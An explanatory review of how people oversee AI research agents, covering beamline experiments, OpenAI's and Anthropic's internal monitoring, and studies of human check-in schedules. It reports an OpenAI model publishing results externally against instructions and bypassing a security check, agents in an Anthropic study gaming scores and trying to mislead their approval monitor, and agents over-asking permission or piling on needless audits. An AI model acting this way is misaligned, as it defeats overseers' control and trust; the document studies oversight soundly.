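In one trace, the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, and the Team Lead confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was in the configuration but had no effect, so a reviewer who checked only the configuration would have approved it. The agent that chooses measurements corrected the code.

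The scientist caught other faults the same way. In one case, the measurements had drifted towards the hexagonal regions instead of the layered ones, which were the target of the study. In another, the analysis had assigned orientations to images with no valid peak. This second fault resembles the poor fits at A-Lab, but here someone was watching the plots and could correct the analysis during the experiment.

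The audit found 392 corrections across the three sessions. The agents found most of the errors, and the scientist was the first to catch 57 (15%). But in the third session, which had the most scientific content, the scientist caught 15 of the 57 errors introduced by the specialist agents (26%), up from 12% in each of the earlier sessions. The agents also caught 19 of the 21 errors that the audit traced to the human side. These were mostly slips, such as a wrong data folder or a value off by a factor of ten.

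The audit is more reliable for totals than for individual cases. Under a strict rule that every link and credit had to be right, a human annotator accepted 18 of 21 sampled correction histories but only 8 of 13 decision histories. Two AI models from a different company accepted 79% to 87% of these histories in larger samples. Because the audit covers only one scientist at one instrument, the shares may also reflect that person's habits.

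The audit takes place afterward and lets reviewers check whether an approval rested on evidence and which kinds of error people caught that the agents had missed.

### Which beamline decisions needed approval?

Under their standing instructions, the agents needed approval for some actions. Luthra and colleagues' main examples are changes to the measurement loop, such as a new objective, search region or rule for choosing positions. The scientist requested 23 such changes that led to measurements, and gave final approval before each changed loop ran. The first new measurement came a median of 22 minutes after the request and 12 minutes after the final approval.

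The change of plan is a sensible place for an approval point because one decision covers many measurements. Asking the scientist to approve every new position would have slowed the loop and given the scientist little information. Without any approval at the change of plan, the system could have measured the wrong target for hours.

The instrument agent often asked about much smaller matters, even requesting permission to change a sample's name slightly. The team suggests that future systems accept low-risk decisions automatically and keep human approval for safety-critical actions and questions of judgement. In these sessions, the name change would count as low-risk, provided that the old and new names remain linked in the data.

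People could also interrupt a motor by hand, issue commands directly, or close the bridge program that connected the agents to the instrument, all without waiting for an agent to ask. Limits on the motors' movement were the main protection against unsafe motion.

The table keeps physical work apart from scientific judgement in the three laboratories.

| Laboratory | Physical service | Scientific judgement before or during the work | Scientific judgement afterwards |
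|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Loading, cleaning, refilling and repairs, perhaps 14 of them | Choice of 57 targets, then no required approval for 353 experiments | Manual refinement of the scans, later an outside critique and a second re-analysis |
| Chalmers yeast system | Moving plates between workstations and restocking | Choice of hypotheses on five of 16 amino acids | Interpretation of the findings |
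| X-ray beamline | Outside the scope of an audit based on messages | 557 recorded decisions, including approval of 23 changes to the loop | Software audit, with samples checked by people |

### What sets a natural review point?

Some moments are much better than others for a review in a physical laboratory, partly because a batch can take hours. A-Lab's furnaces heat at 2 °C a minute up to 300 °C, which takes more than two hours. For a target that needs 1,000 °C, they then heat faster, reach that temperature in about 47 more minutes, and hold the samples there for four hours. This ties up eight samples for about seven hours, plus cooling time.

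Human checks are useful before heating starts and after the scans, because stopping the furnace partway through a bad recipe doesn't recover the mixture. Scanning eight samples takes 64 minutes, so an expert could review one batch's scans while the next batch heats, without leaving the furnaces idle. In the yeast experiments, the machines measured growth over time but the cells' chemistry only at the end, so a reviewer who came early would have had only growth data.

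Instrument time matters more at the beamline. All the agents share one instrument and one sample, so adding agents doesn't add measurements. Scientists get the beam for a limited session, and before the agent team existed, a complex change could wait months for the next session. Waiting twenty minutes for an answer wastes beam time that the team may not get back, and so does spending an evening measuring the wrong region. Preparing the next change while the current measurements continue reduces the time lost to waiting without adding to the time spent measuring the wrong region.

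People should review an experiment before it uses expensive or irreplaceable material. A-Lab excluded very rare elements and chose targets with available ingredients, so one failed powder was a small loss. At a beamline, the scarce material may be the sample itself, since its state can change irreversibly during measurement. A short trial on a less important part of the film would give the scientist results to judge before the beam reaches the important part.

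People also need to make decisions about physical hazards in advance, because a later review can't undo an injury or a broken detector. A person is too slow to approve every motor movement, but people can set a safe range and let fixed limits enforce it. The agents should have to ask before leaving that range. A-Lab's exclusion of toxic and radioactive elements worked similarly, with one human decision covering all 353 experiments.

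A technician visits when the clean holders run out, whether or not there are results worth reading. A laboratory could make restocking coincide with scientific review by choosing how many holders to stock. At A-Lab's pace of 21 experiments a day, a technician would need to restock a supply of 40 holders about every two days. If the laboratory sent the latest 40 scans to a chemist on the same day and waited for a reply before loading more holders, each restocking would also serve as a scientific approval point.

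## How do AI companies supervise agents that do their own research?

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI agents to help develop their next models. In 2026 both published figures on how much research the agents do and how people oversee it. The companies compiled these figures themselves from internal records, sometimes using AI to classify the data.

### How often does OpenAI's research intern need help?

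OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

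OpenAI measured how often its agents succeeded at tasks that its research staff gave them between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one intervention.

Those hours are estimates of how long a person would take. An agent might finish a "six-hour" task in forty minutes or take all night, so the figure doesn't measure how long agents work unsupervised.

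OpenAI treats interventions as a sign of how much human steering the agents need, but it doesn't specify what counts as one. Supplying a missing file path and pointing out that the agent is testing the wrong hypothesis might both count. The measure also puts a task with one intervention in the same group as a task with ten.

The figure also can't show whether the interventions helped. Suppose researchers intervene in 60 of 100 tasks and 40 of those succeed, while 30 of the other 40 succeed without intervention. Then 57% of the successes involved an intervention, even though the tasks without one succeeded more often (75% against 67%). This could easily happen if researchers intervene mainly when a task is going badly. To measure the benefit, OpenAI would have to compare similar tasks with and without interventions.

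The amount of agent work per person is easier to interpret. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. At that ratio, a researcher who spent the whole day reading agents' work would have, on average, about 19 minutes for each hour of it. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

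Usage also varies widely among researchers. The median researcher uses more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while the 90th percentile is above $7,000. If spending roughly tracks agent-hours, the heaviest users have far less than 19 minutes for each agent-hour.

### Why did OpenAI pause a long-running model?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model took actions that its users hadn't authorised and that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed. In one case, it published results outside the company despite instructions to share them only internally. In another, it got around a security check while looking for other systems' private solutions. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it for limited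 use several weeks before publishing the account.

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. They fail when each step looks acceptable but the steps together cause harm. For example, the plant scientist might see no problem with an agent copying her photographs, compressing them, and moving the file to a shared folder. But if the folder were public, those steps would release her unpublished data.

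OpenAI therefore supplemented its action-by-action controls with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops. If the sequence appears to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews it and can let the model continue if it was a false alarm. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily. OpenAI doesn't describe a maximum time between human checks, so a session that never triggers the monitor could run for as long as the user leaves it alone.

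OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It also reports no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI gives no detection rate, and catching known failures is easier than catching new ones. The company has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt people less. This is worthwhile if it removes false alarms, because users who get many of them may start resuming sessions without looking.

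More frequent scheduled reviews would not have solved the publishing problem. The model took about an hour to find a way past its restrictions, and outsiders had already used the results by the time OpenAI withdrew them, so even a nightly review would probably have come too late. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained them further to address this. Until such training is reliable, a person who checks a long run could remind the model of its restrictions as well as read its results.

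Restricting one model may not reduce the amount of research people have to supervise. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted another model, Astra, to more secure computing environments. In the following week, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, but the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the loss, so reviewers would have had nearly as much computation to oversee as before.

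### What does it mean for Claude to "lead" research?

Anthropic published its own measurements of R&D automation on 17 September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without a person. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

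Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, the "leads" level, in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3. An AI system at AL5 would find a problem, decide how to solve it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

The company based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The exact percentage therefore deserves some caution, especially since the two human readers in Ding and colleagues' survey agreed on a system's autonomy level only half the time. But if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a few borderline ratings can't explain a rise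 from under 1% to 26% in six months.

Like King's levels of autonomy, the index doesn't specify how often people check in. An agent given a single high-level prompt probably works unsupervised for longer than one under close direction, but the 26% figure doesn't measure how much longer.

Anthropic has since given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data and interviews with its researchers. From these, METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a wide uncertainty range for this estimate, about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder for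 others to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

METR's estimate is about the speed of development, not supervision. But if development goes twice as fast and people still meet every Monday, each meeting has to cover twice as much change.

### What can one check-in cover among 30,000 agents?

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software does almost all the checking. The table uses figures from Mint and from Raj, in *AI is now building AI*.

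| Check | When it happens | Amount of work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online monitor | Before each action, usually within seconds | More than 1 billion decisions in August, with about 1 in 47,000 blocked | Software |
| Offline monitor | After the action | About 100,000 transcripts flagged each week | Software |
| Escalation | After the offline monitor's review | About 50 cases a week | People |

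People thus see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. According to Business Today, the offline system flags one or two transcripts per 1,000, so there must be between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, or one to two million for every escalated case. Over a full week, 30,000 agents work about 5 million hours, or 100,000 hours per escalated case, which is more than eleven years of nonstop work for a single agent.

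These escalations are safety checks. Researchers presumably also read the results of agents they started themselves, and Anthropic's figures don't include those readings, so people probably look at more than 50 pieces of work a week.

Still, no company could review this many agents closely by hand. Spending ten minutes a day on each of the 30,000 would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight-hour days. Ten minutes also wouldn't be enough for a careful review. If all the billion decisions came from this platform, each agent made about 1,100 a day, and the reviewer would have to judge nearly two per second.

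In one check-in, a person can therefore review a few finished results, a summary, or a rule that the software applies to every agent. Reviewing the rule has the widest effect, because if the person finds that the monitor overlooks a certain kind of action and corrects it, the correction applies to every agent. A bad rule is dangerous for the same reason, since it would let the same fault through 30,000 times.

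People who read only the most urgent cases can't learn what the monitor misses. They would also need to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. If 1% of those transcripts contained a certain fault, a sample of 50 would include at least one example 39% of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so 95% of the time. Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare faults, so it would have to supplement the review of escalated cases rather than replace it.

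The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest remaining step limits the benefit of speeding up the others. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, writing it instantly would make the whole process only five times faster. To go faster still, the company would have to add reviewers, review less of the code or hand more of the review to software.

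### How do Anthropic's automated alignment researchers work?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a smaller group of agents and gives much more detail about who approves what. The study, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. One is sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

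A run begins with four agents that survey the literature. Five others then work in parallel on one kind of bad behaviour. Each chooses a training method, writes a short paper describing it, and submits the code. After approval, the agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scores the result and posts it for the other agents to see. The agent then starts a fresh session with notes on what it has already tried. It continues for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving.

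Software, rather than a person, must approve every training run before it starts. One monitor reads the code and rejects it if the agent is copying a frontier model's behaviour, using a larger model to generate data, or training on material from the tests. The agents must also write a short paper before they see any results, so they can't change their explanation afterwards. A second monitor checks that the paper matches the code. Any edit to the code requires a new approval.

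People chose the ten behaviours, selected and validated the tests, and wrote the rules. Chen and colleagues describe no human approval during a run, so a run can go unsupervised for 48 hours and cover about 150 methods. Their longest runs lasted a week, with 12 agents working on each of two larger models.

Cost helps explain why nobody reads everything. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 at the study's estimate of $4 an hour each, not counting the processors that train the models. A person spending ten minutes on each of the 150 papers would need 25 hours and cost $3,750 at the $150 an hour the study paid its human researchers. Reading only the ten highest-scoring methods would cost about $250.

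### Did the agents need human ideas?

A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If training raises the result from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, the method has closed 0.3 of the 0.4 gap, or 75%. The agents had to improve the geometric mean of this score across three to five tests (for three tests, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together). A method that scores 80% on two tests and zero on the third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring one test.

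For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on an extra test that the agents never saw. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents did more than tailor their methods to the tests they were trying to pass.

The study also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas on seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method in each run closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as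 a direct comparison.

A second experiment is more useful for scheduling check-ins. The team started each of 30 runs with a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents had to try the human idea first but could later abandon it. Both groups reached similar scores. On tasks like these, a person who suggests a method at the start and never returns seems to add little. The experiment doesn't test the value of someone who returns to judge the results after the agents have tried 20 methods.

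The team also tried the approach on a much more capable model. In about 60 hours, a single agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent was trying to raise scores on the same behavioural audit used for this comparison, which covered only the ten behaviours, so the result doesn't show that the two versions are about equally safe overall.

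### What did the software monitors catch?

After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' work and reasoning for cheating. It found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. In ten, it built training data to resemble a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approves methods. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its behaviour.

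The approval rules were poorly suited to the most common kind of cheating, which was rerunning the same code. Code that has passed once can pass again, because rerunning it doesn't break the rules on training data. Limiting repeats or averaging several runs would address this with less effort than human review. Attempts to mislead the monitor are a better reason to call in a person, because they also cast doubt on that agent's other approvals. The monitor that found these attempts ran only after the work was over, so it couldn't pause a run.

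The true rate may be higher than 2.4%, since the monitor counts only the cheating it detects. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor detected most of the cheating, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

Automatic scoring works here because people had already built tests for all ten behaviours. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research lacks such clear measures, so agents could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Anthropic concluded from an earlier study of automated researchers that designing good evaluations was replacing proposing and running ideas as the main bottleneck. A person with one day to spend on a 48-hour run would therefore probably do more good by checking the tests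 before the run starts than by suggesting a method.

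## Does stopping for human approval more often improve the research?

Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a human idea at the start of a run barely changed their final scores, but they didn't test repeated human involvement. Measuring the effect of repeated involvement requires running the same system on the same problems with different numbers of stops. AutoResearchClaw's developers did this in 2026 with seven schedules and ten topics. Two earlier systems, the Virtual Lab and Agent Laboratory, offer weaker evidence on the same question.

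### The Virtual Lab

Kyle Swanson, James Zou, John Pak and their colleagues described the Virtual Lab in *Nature* in July 2025. In this system, a person gives a scientific problem to an AI agent that acts as principal investigator, and this agent chooses the specialists it needs. For a coronavirus project, it created agents for immunology, computational biology and machine learning. Every project also has an agent that criticises the others' work, according to Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025).

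The agents work in meetings. A person sets the agenda and gives feedback, although the commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* says the principal investigator agent sets agendas, so the two may share this job. Zou's slides in *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists* show the specialists responding to the agenda, the critic commenting, and the principal investigator summing up and asking further questions. This cycle can repeat several times. A meeting takes seconds or minutes, and several can run at once.

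In a few days the agents built a method for designing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. They produced 92 modified versions of four known nanobodies. Farley, writing for the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, where Pak works, reports that two of these showed particular promise against new strains in Pak's laboratory.

Zou estimates that he and his group intervene about 1% of the time. A community review of the preprint on PREreview notes that the agents wrote 99% of the words, but that it is unclear how many were useful. People also had to correct errors, including basic faults in reading and writing files.

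The share of words or time people contributed is a poor measure of their influence. Their main instruction throughout was to avoid ideas that would be too expensive to test in the laboratory, and one such sentence can rule out a whole class of designs. The project also used only one check-in schedule, and the PREreview commenters point out that nobody compared it with a simpler set-up, such as ChatGPT alone. The project is good evidence that lightly supervised agents can design nanobodies that bind, but it can't show whether closer supervision would have produced better ones.

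### Agent Laboratory compares seven stops with none

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared autonomous and co-pilot modes of a system that takes a person's research idea through seven subtasks: literature review, planning, data preparation, experiments, interpretation, report writing and refinement. In autonomous mode, the person supplies the idea and nobody intervenes after that. In co-pilot mode, the system stops after each subtask, and a person either lets it continue or makes it repeat the subtask with written advice.

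The time between stops was short. With o1-mini, one of the OpenAI models in the study, the whole workflow took about an hour on average, and the longest subtask, running the experiments, took 35 minutes.

In the autonomous test, the system wrote 15 papers, one for each combination of five questions and three models. Ten PhD students reviewed three papers each. In the co-pilot test, each researcher produced one paper on a topic of their own and one on a question from the list. All average ratings fall on exact quarter points, which suggests only four researchers took part and produced eight papers. Outside reviewers then scored those papers.

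The published gains are measured against the average of all three autonomous models, but the co-pilot runs used o1-mini for everything except the literature review. The table therefore also compares the co-pilot papers with o1-mini's autonomous papers, which is fairer.

| Reviewers' rating | Autonomous, three models | Autonomous, o1-mini | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 10 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.38 |
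| Quality, out of 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| Soundness, out of 4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.38 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.63 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| Contribution, out of 4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.13 |

When the model is the same, the gain in quality falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and the gain in soundness rises from 0.48 to 0.68. Significance and contribution barely change. Stopping for human approval seems to have made the papers sounder and clearer without making the findings more important.

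The researchers who guided the runs rated the experiments 2.38 out of 5, compared with 3.2 from the students who read o1-mini's autonomous papers, and they also rated the system less useful. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what a researcher has in mind. The guiding researchers also knew which experiments they had asked for, so they would notice a missing one when an outside reader might not.

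The paper's abstract states that human feedback "significantly improves" the research, but that claim is too strong for a sample of about eight papers. The overall gain of 0.58 is close to the 0.5 gap between the best and worst models in autonomous mode. Even if the gain is real, comparing seven stops with none can't show whether three would have been enough.

### Seven schedules for the same system

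AutoResearchClaw, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2026, groups its 23 stages into three phases. In the discovery phase, it searches the literature and forms hypotheses. In the experimentation phase, it writes and runs code, then decides whether to proceed, refine the experiment, or go back and form a new hypothesis. In the writing phase, it drafts and revises the paper and checks the citations. Agents with opposing roles debate the hypotheses and, later, the results.

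The developers ran the system on ten topics under seven schedules, for a total of 70 runs. Their benchmark restricts topics to small machine learning comparisons, such as between ways of scaling data or tuning a model, that an ordinary processor core can finish in under ten minutes. In place of a live researcher, the developers used scripted interventions, which are pieces of guidance written in advance and inserted during a run. Schedules that covered the same stage received the same guidance there.

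A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The last column shows acceptance rates recalculated over all ten topics, because the published rates leave out runs that produced no valid paper.

| Schedule | Where guidance arrives | Interventions | Valid papers | Mean score of valid papers | Published acceptance | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
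| Gate-Only | Stages 5, 9, 20 | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| CoPilot | Stages 5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20, plus SmartPause stops | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight phase boundaries | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Stages 5, 8, 9 | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Stages 14, 17, 20 | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |

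The six numbered stages are literature screening (5), hypothesis generation (8), experiment design (9), result analysis (14), paper drafting (17) and the final quality check (20).

CoPilot's 87.5% is seven acceptable papers out of eight, which leaves out two failed runs. Those runs should count, because a user who starts a run wants to know the chance of getting an acceptable paper at all. Including them lowers CoPilot's rate to 70%. Post-Experiment's rate falls the most, from 50% to 30%, because four of its ten runs produced nothing valid.

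The mean scores have the same problem. If each failed run gets a score of 1, the lowest on the scale, CoPilot's mean drops from 7.27 to 6.02 while Step-by-Step's stays at 5.19. This cuts CoPilot's lead from 2.1 points to 0.8.

The number of stops predicts these results poorly. Thorough has eight stops and three accepted papers, the same number of acceptances as two of the schedules with three stops. Gate-Only also has three stops, spread from the literature to the final check, and has five accepted papers. Comparing the three schedules with three stops comes closest to holding frequency fixed while changing the timing, although a gap of two papers in ten could easily be luck.

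### What did early and late guidance repair?

Pre-Experiment guidance mainly addressed feasibility. On one topic, it cut the plan from 240 combinations of conditions, more than the system could test within its budget, to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But a feasible experiment can still lead to a paper that overstates its results, and the average score was only 0.25 higher than under Full-Auto.

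Post-Experiment guidance directed the system to match its conclusions to the measurements and state their limits. The average rose by about one point, but this guidance came too late to help a run whose experiments had failed.

Of the 13 invalid runs across all schedules, 11 ended at stage 17, where the system stops before drafting a paper if it has no usable measurements. Some lacked a software package or couldn't load their data, while others had planned more work than the budget allowed. A person who reviews the plan early could catch a design that exceeds the budget, but a missing package becomes obvious only when the code runs, between stages 9 and 14, and CoPilot has no planned stop there.

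CoPilot combines the early and late guidance and scores 3.24 points higher than Full-Auto, although the separate gains from each kind of guidance add up to only 1.30. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra gain to each kind fixing a different weakness. This is plausible, since careful claims are more valuable when the experiment worked. But ten topics are limited evidence for such a large extra gain, especially as the averages cover different sets of surviving papers.

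### A paper of real but useless numbers

Topic T10 shows how the right question can save an experiment. The system had to compare several ways of splitting a small dataset for cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will handle new data by repeatedly training it on part of the available data and testing it on the rest.

The Full-Auto run compared eight strategies and recorded zero bias and zero variance for all eight. Identical results can't show which strategy is better, but the system still wrote a complete paper.

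The paper passed the software's check for invented numbers. During a run, the software records every value the experiments produce, then rejects the paper if a number in the abstract, experiments or results matches no recorded value. The zeros on T10 were real measurements from a useless experiment, so each one had a match.

In the CoPilot run, the system had guidance to check that the strategies gave different results, that the slowest one fit within the time budget, and that the paper claimed only what was in the logs. This run compared nine pipelines, found differences among them, and scored 8.0, while the Full-Auto run scored 4.0.

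A software check in the Full-Auto run flagged the identical conditions and zero variance, but the run continued. If that warning had triggered a pause, anyone could have seen that eight identical results needed investigating. Beel and colleagues found a similar fault in Sakana's system, whose code repeatedly tested the same setting, and Agent Laboratory sometimes reported 0% accuracy for every method it tried. Pausing whenever all conditions give exactly the same result would take little effort and guard against this kind of error.

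The scripted guidance fits the T10 failure so closely that its writer may have already seen a run collapse into zeros. If so, the comparison partly measures the value of hindsight. A live researcher new to the topic might not have asked that question before the experiment, though they would have asked it after seeing the results.

### How does SmartPause decide to stop?

SmartPause, which calls the researcher when the system's estimated uncertainty exceeds an adaptive threshold, adds stops to CoPilot's six planned ones. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.6 for experiment design, and the system estimates its uncertainty about a new design at 0.5. It proceeds. If the researcher then overrules several designs, the threshold might fall to 0.4, and the same estimate would cause a pause. If she approves nearly everything, the threshold rises and she sees fewer designs. (These numbers are only an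 illustration.)

This learning rule assumes that an approval means the work was good. If a tired researcher approves work without reading it, the system learns to stop pausing for her approval just when her approvals are least reliable. Occasional random pauses, regardless of the threshold, would show whether she still agreed with the kinds of decisions she no longer routinely saw.

SmartPause wasn't one of the seven schedules, so its effect is mixed with that of CoPilot's planned stops. It is also unclear how well the threshold would adapt to a real person, because the responses were scripted.

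### Did the extra stops make the papers worse?

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted guidance beats both full autonomy and approval at every stage. The advantage over full autonomy is better supported than the advantage over approval at every stage.

Step-by-Step gives the same guidance as CoPilot at CoPilot's six planned stages and also stops at 17 others, where the script mostly just approves the work. Liu and colleagues suggest that these approvals "add noise without information". But a bare approval only lets the system do what it would have done anyway, so it isn't clear why 17 of them would lower a paper's score by two points. Perhaps the word "approved" in an agent's instructions makes later agents less critical. The developers could test this by removing only the approval messages.

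Another explanation is that CoPilot received more advice than the table indicates. The table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the paper's text gives 19 and 29. The larger figures may include stops added by SmartPause and stops repeated when the system returns to an earlier stage after a failed experiment, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. CoPilot had about a quarter as many interventions as Step-by-Step by the table's count and about two-thirds as many by the text's. Some of the extra interventions may have given CoPilot advice that Step-by-Step never received.

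Luck is a third possibility, and the acceptance counts are too small to rule it out. If CoPilot and Step-by-Step were equally good, their counts would still differ by at least two papers about 65% of the time. A gap as large as the one between CoPilot (seven accepted papers) and Full-Auto (two) would arise by chance only about 7% of the time.

The scores are more informative. In a separate experiment, the developers ran Full-Auto three times per topic and kept the best paper, which raised the mean score from 4.03 to 5.62 without any human guidance. If scores from repeated runs follow a bell curve, the best of three will average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation is about 1.9 points. That makes the two-point gap between CoPilot and Step-by-Step a little over twice its standard error. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But the estimate is rough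 because it combines two experiments that weren't designed to be compared, and CoPilot was the best of seven schedules, which makes a large gap more likely by chance.

### How much do the scores mean?

The T10 scores came from stage 20, the system's own quality check. If the other scores did too, several schedules included guidance at the same stage that graded the paper. The two lowest-scoring schedules, Full-Auto and Pre-Experiment, had no guidance at stage 20, while every schedule known to have it averaged above 5. Some of the improvement might therefore come from tailoring papers to the quality check rather than from better research.

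The grader can also miss serious faults. When the developers switched off the number check, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but a manual inspection found invented values in three of the five. In Agent Laboratory, automated reviewers gave papers an average score of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8.

In a second test by Liu and colleagues, a separate set of AI judges inspected the code and results as well as the written analysis. The test covered 25 topics but did not go as far as a complete paper. On a scale from 0 to 1, CoPilot scored 0.648 and Full-Auto 0.596. Most of the improvement was in how the system analysed its results. The baseline, The AI Scientist, scored 0.419. It had no human guidance, so Full-Auto's 42% lead over it is a fairer comparison than CoPilot's advertised 55%.

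Guidance improved results by about 9% in the larger test and 80% in the smaller one (from 4.03 to 7.27). These results don't contradict each other, because the larger test leaves out the writing stages, where humans give some of CoPilot's guidance. But they make the 80% gain a poor estimate of how much human advice improves the underlying experiments.

The scripted approvals are also a poor model of a person who checks every stage. All 20 audited papers from Full-Auto and Step-by-Step had the abstract before the title, which a live reviewer would have noticed on opening the finished paper. Unlike a script, though, a live reviewer might also have grown tired by the fifteenth request. The Step-by-Step result is therefore evidence against approval without scrutiny, but it doesn't show what 23 careful readings would achieve.

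### What did people contribute when they stepped in?

Records from other research agents suggest that the content of interventions matters more than their number. The agent in *Pando* (2026), a study of methods for explaining what language models do, received 22 human inputs in 25.5 hours, about one every 70 minutes. Four of them restarted the agent after it ran out of room for text. None of the 22 pointed it towards any of its nine breakthroughs. The most consequential input came after 3 hours 44 minutes, when the agent was making only small adjustments and a person told it to try more radical approaches.

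Technical contributions from people had mixed results. People persuaded the same agent to test a method it had already judged unpromising, and the test confirmed the agent's judgment. But they also rewrote the evaluation program to run five times faster, a speedup that would have justified an interruption at almost any point.

General advice can steer a project more than the people giving it intend. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) gives a complete list of four human interventions, including the original brief. One asked for bolder ideas and offered five example directions, and the agent later tried versions of all five. This request counts as only one intervention, although it shaped the rest of the research.

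One well-timed comment may also save computing time. In *RSI-Master* (2026), an expert studied the results of an agent that was trying to improve a model's performance on a mathematics competition. With the expert's guidance, the score reached 26.67% within 1.65 hours, while the original run stayed at 23.33% for its full 12 hours. The example is encouraging, but it is very weak evidence because the competition has 30 problems, so the scores differ by only one correct answer.

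Human intervention sometimes helps by reducing the amount of checking. In *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), agents working on chip design kept adding audits and paperwork until these displaced the research. In one project, four of the 16 human interventions hand-picked for study cut this back. Because of that selection, 25% isn't a general rate, but the cases show why both software and human reviews need limits.

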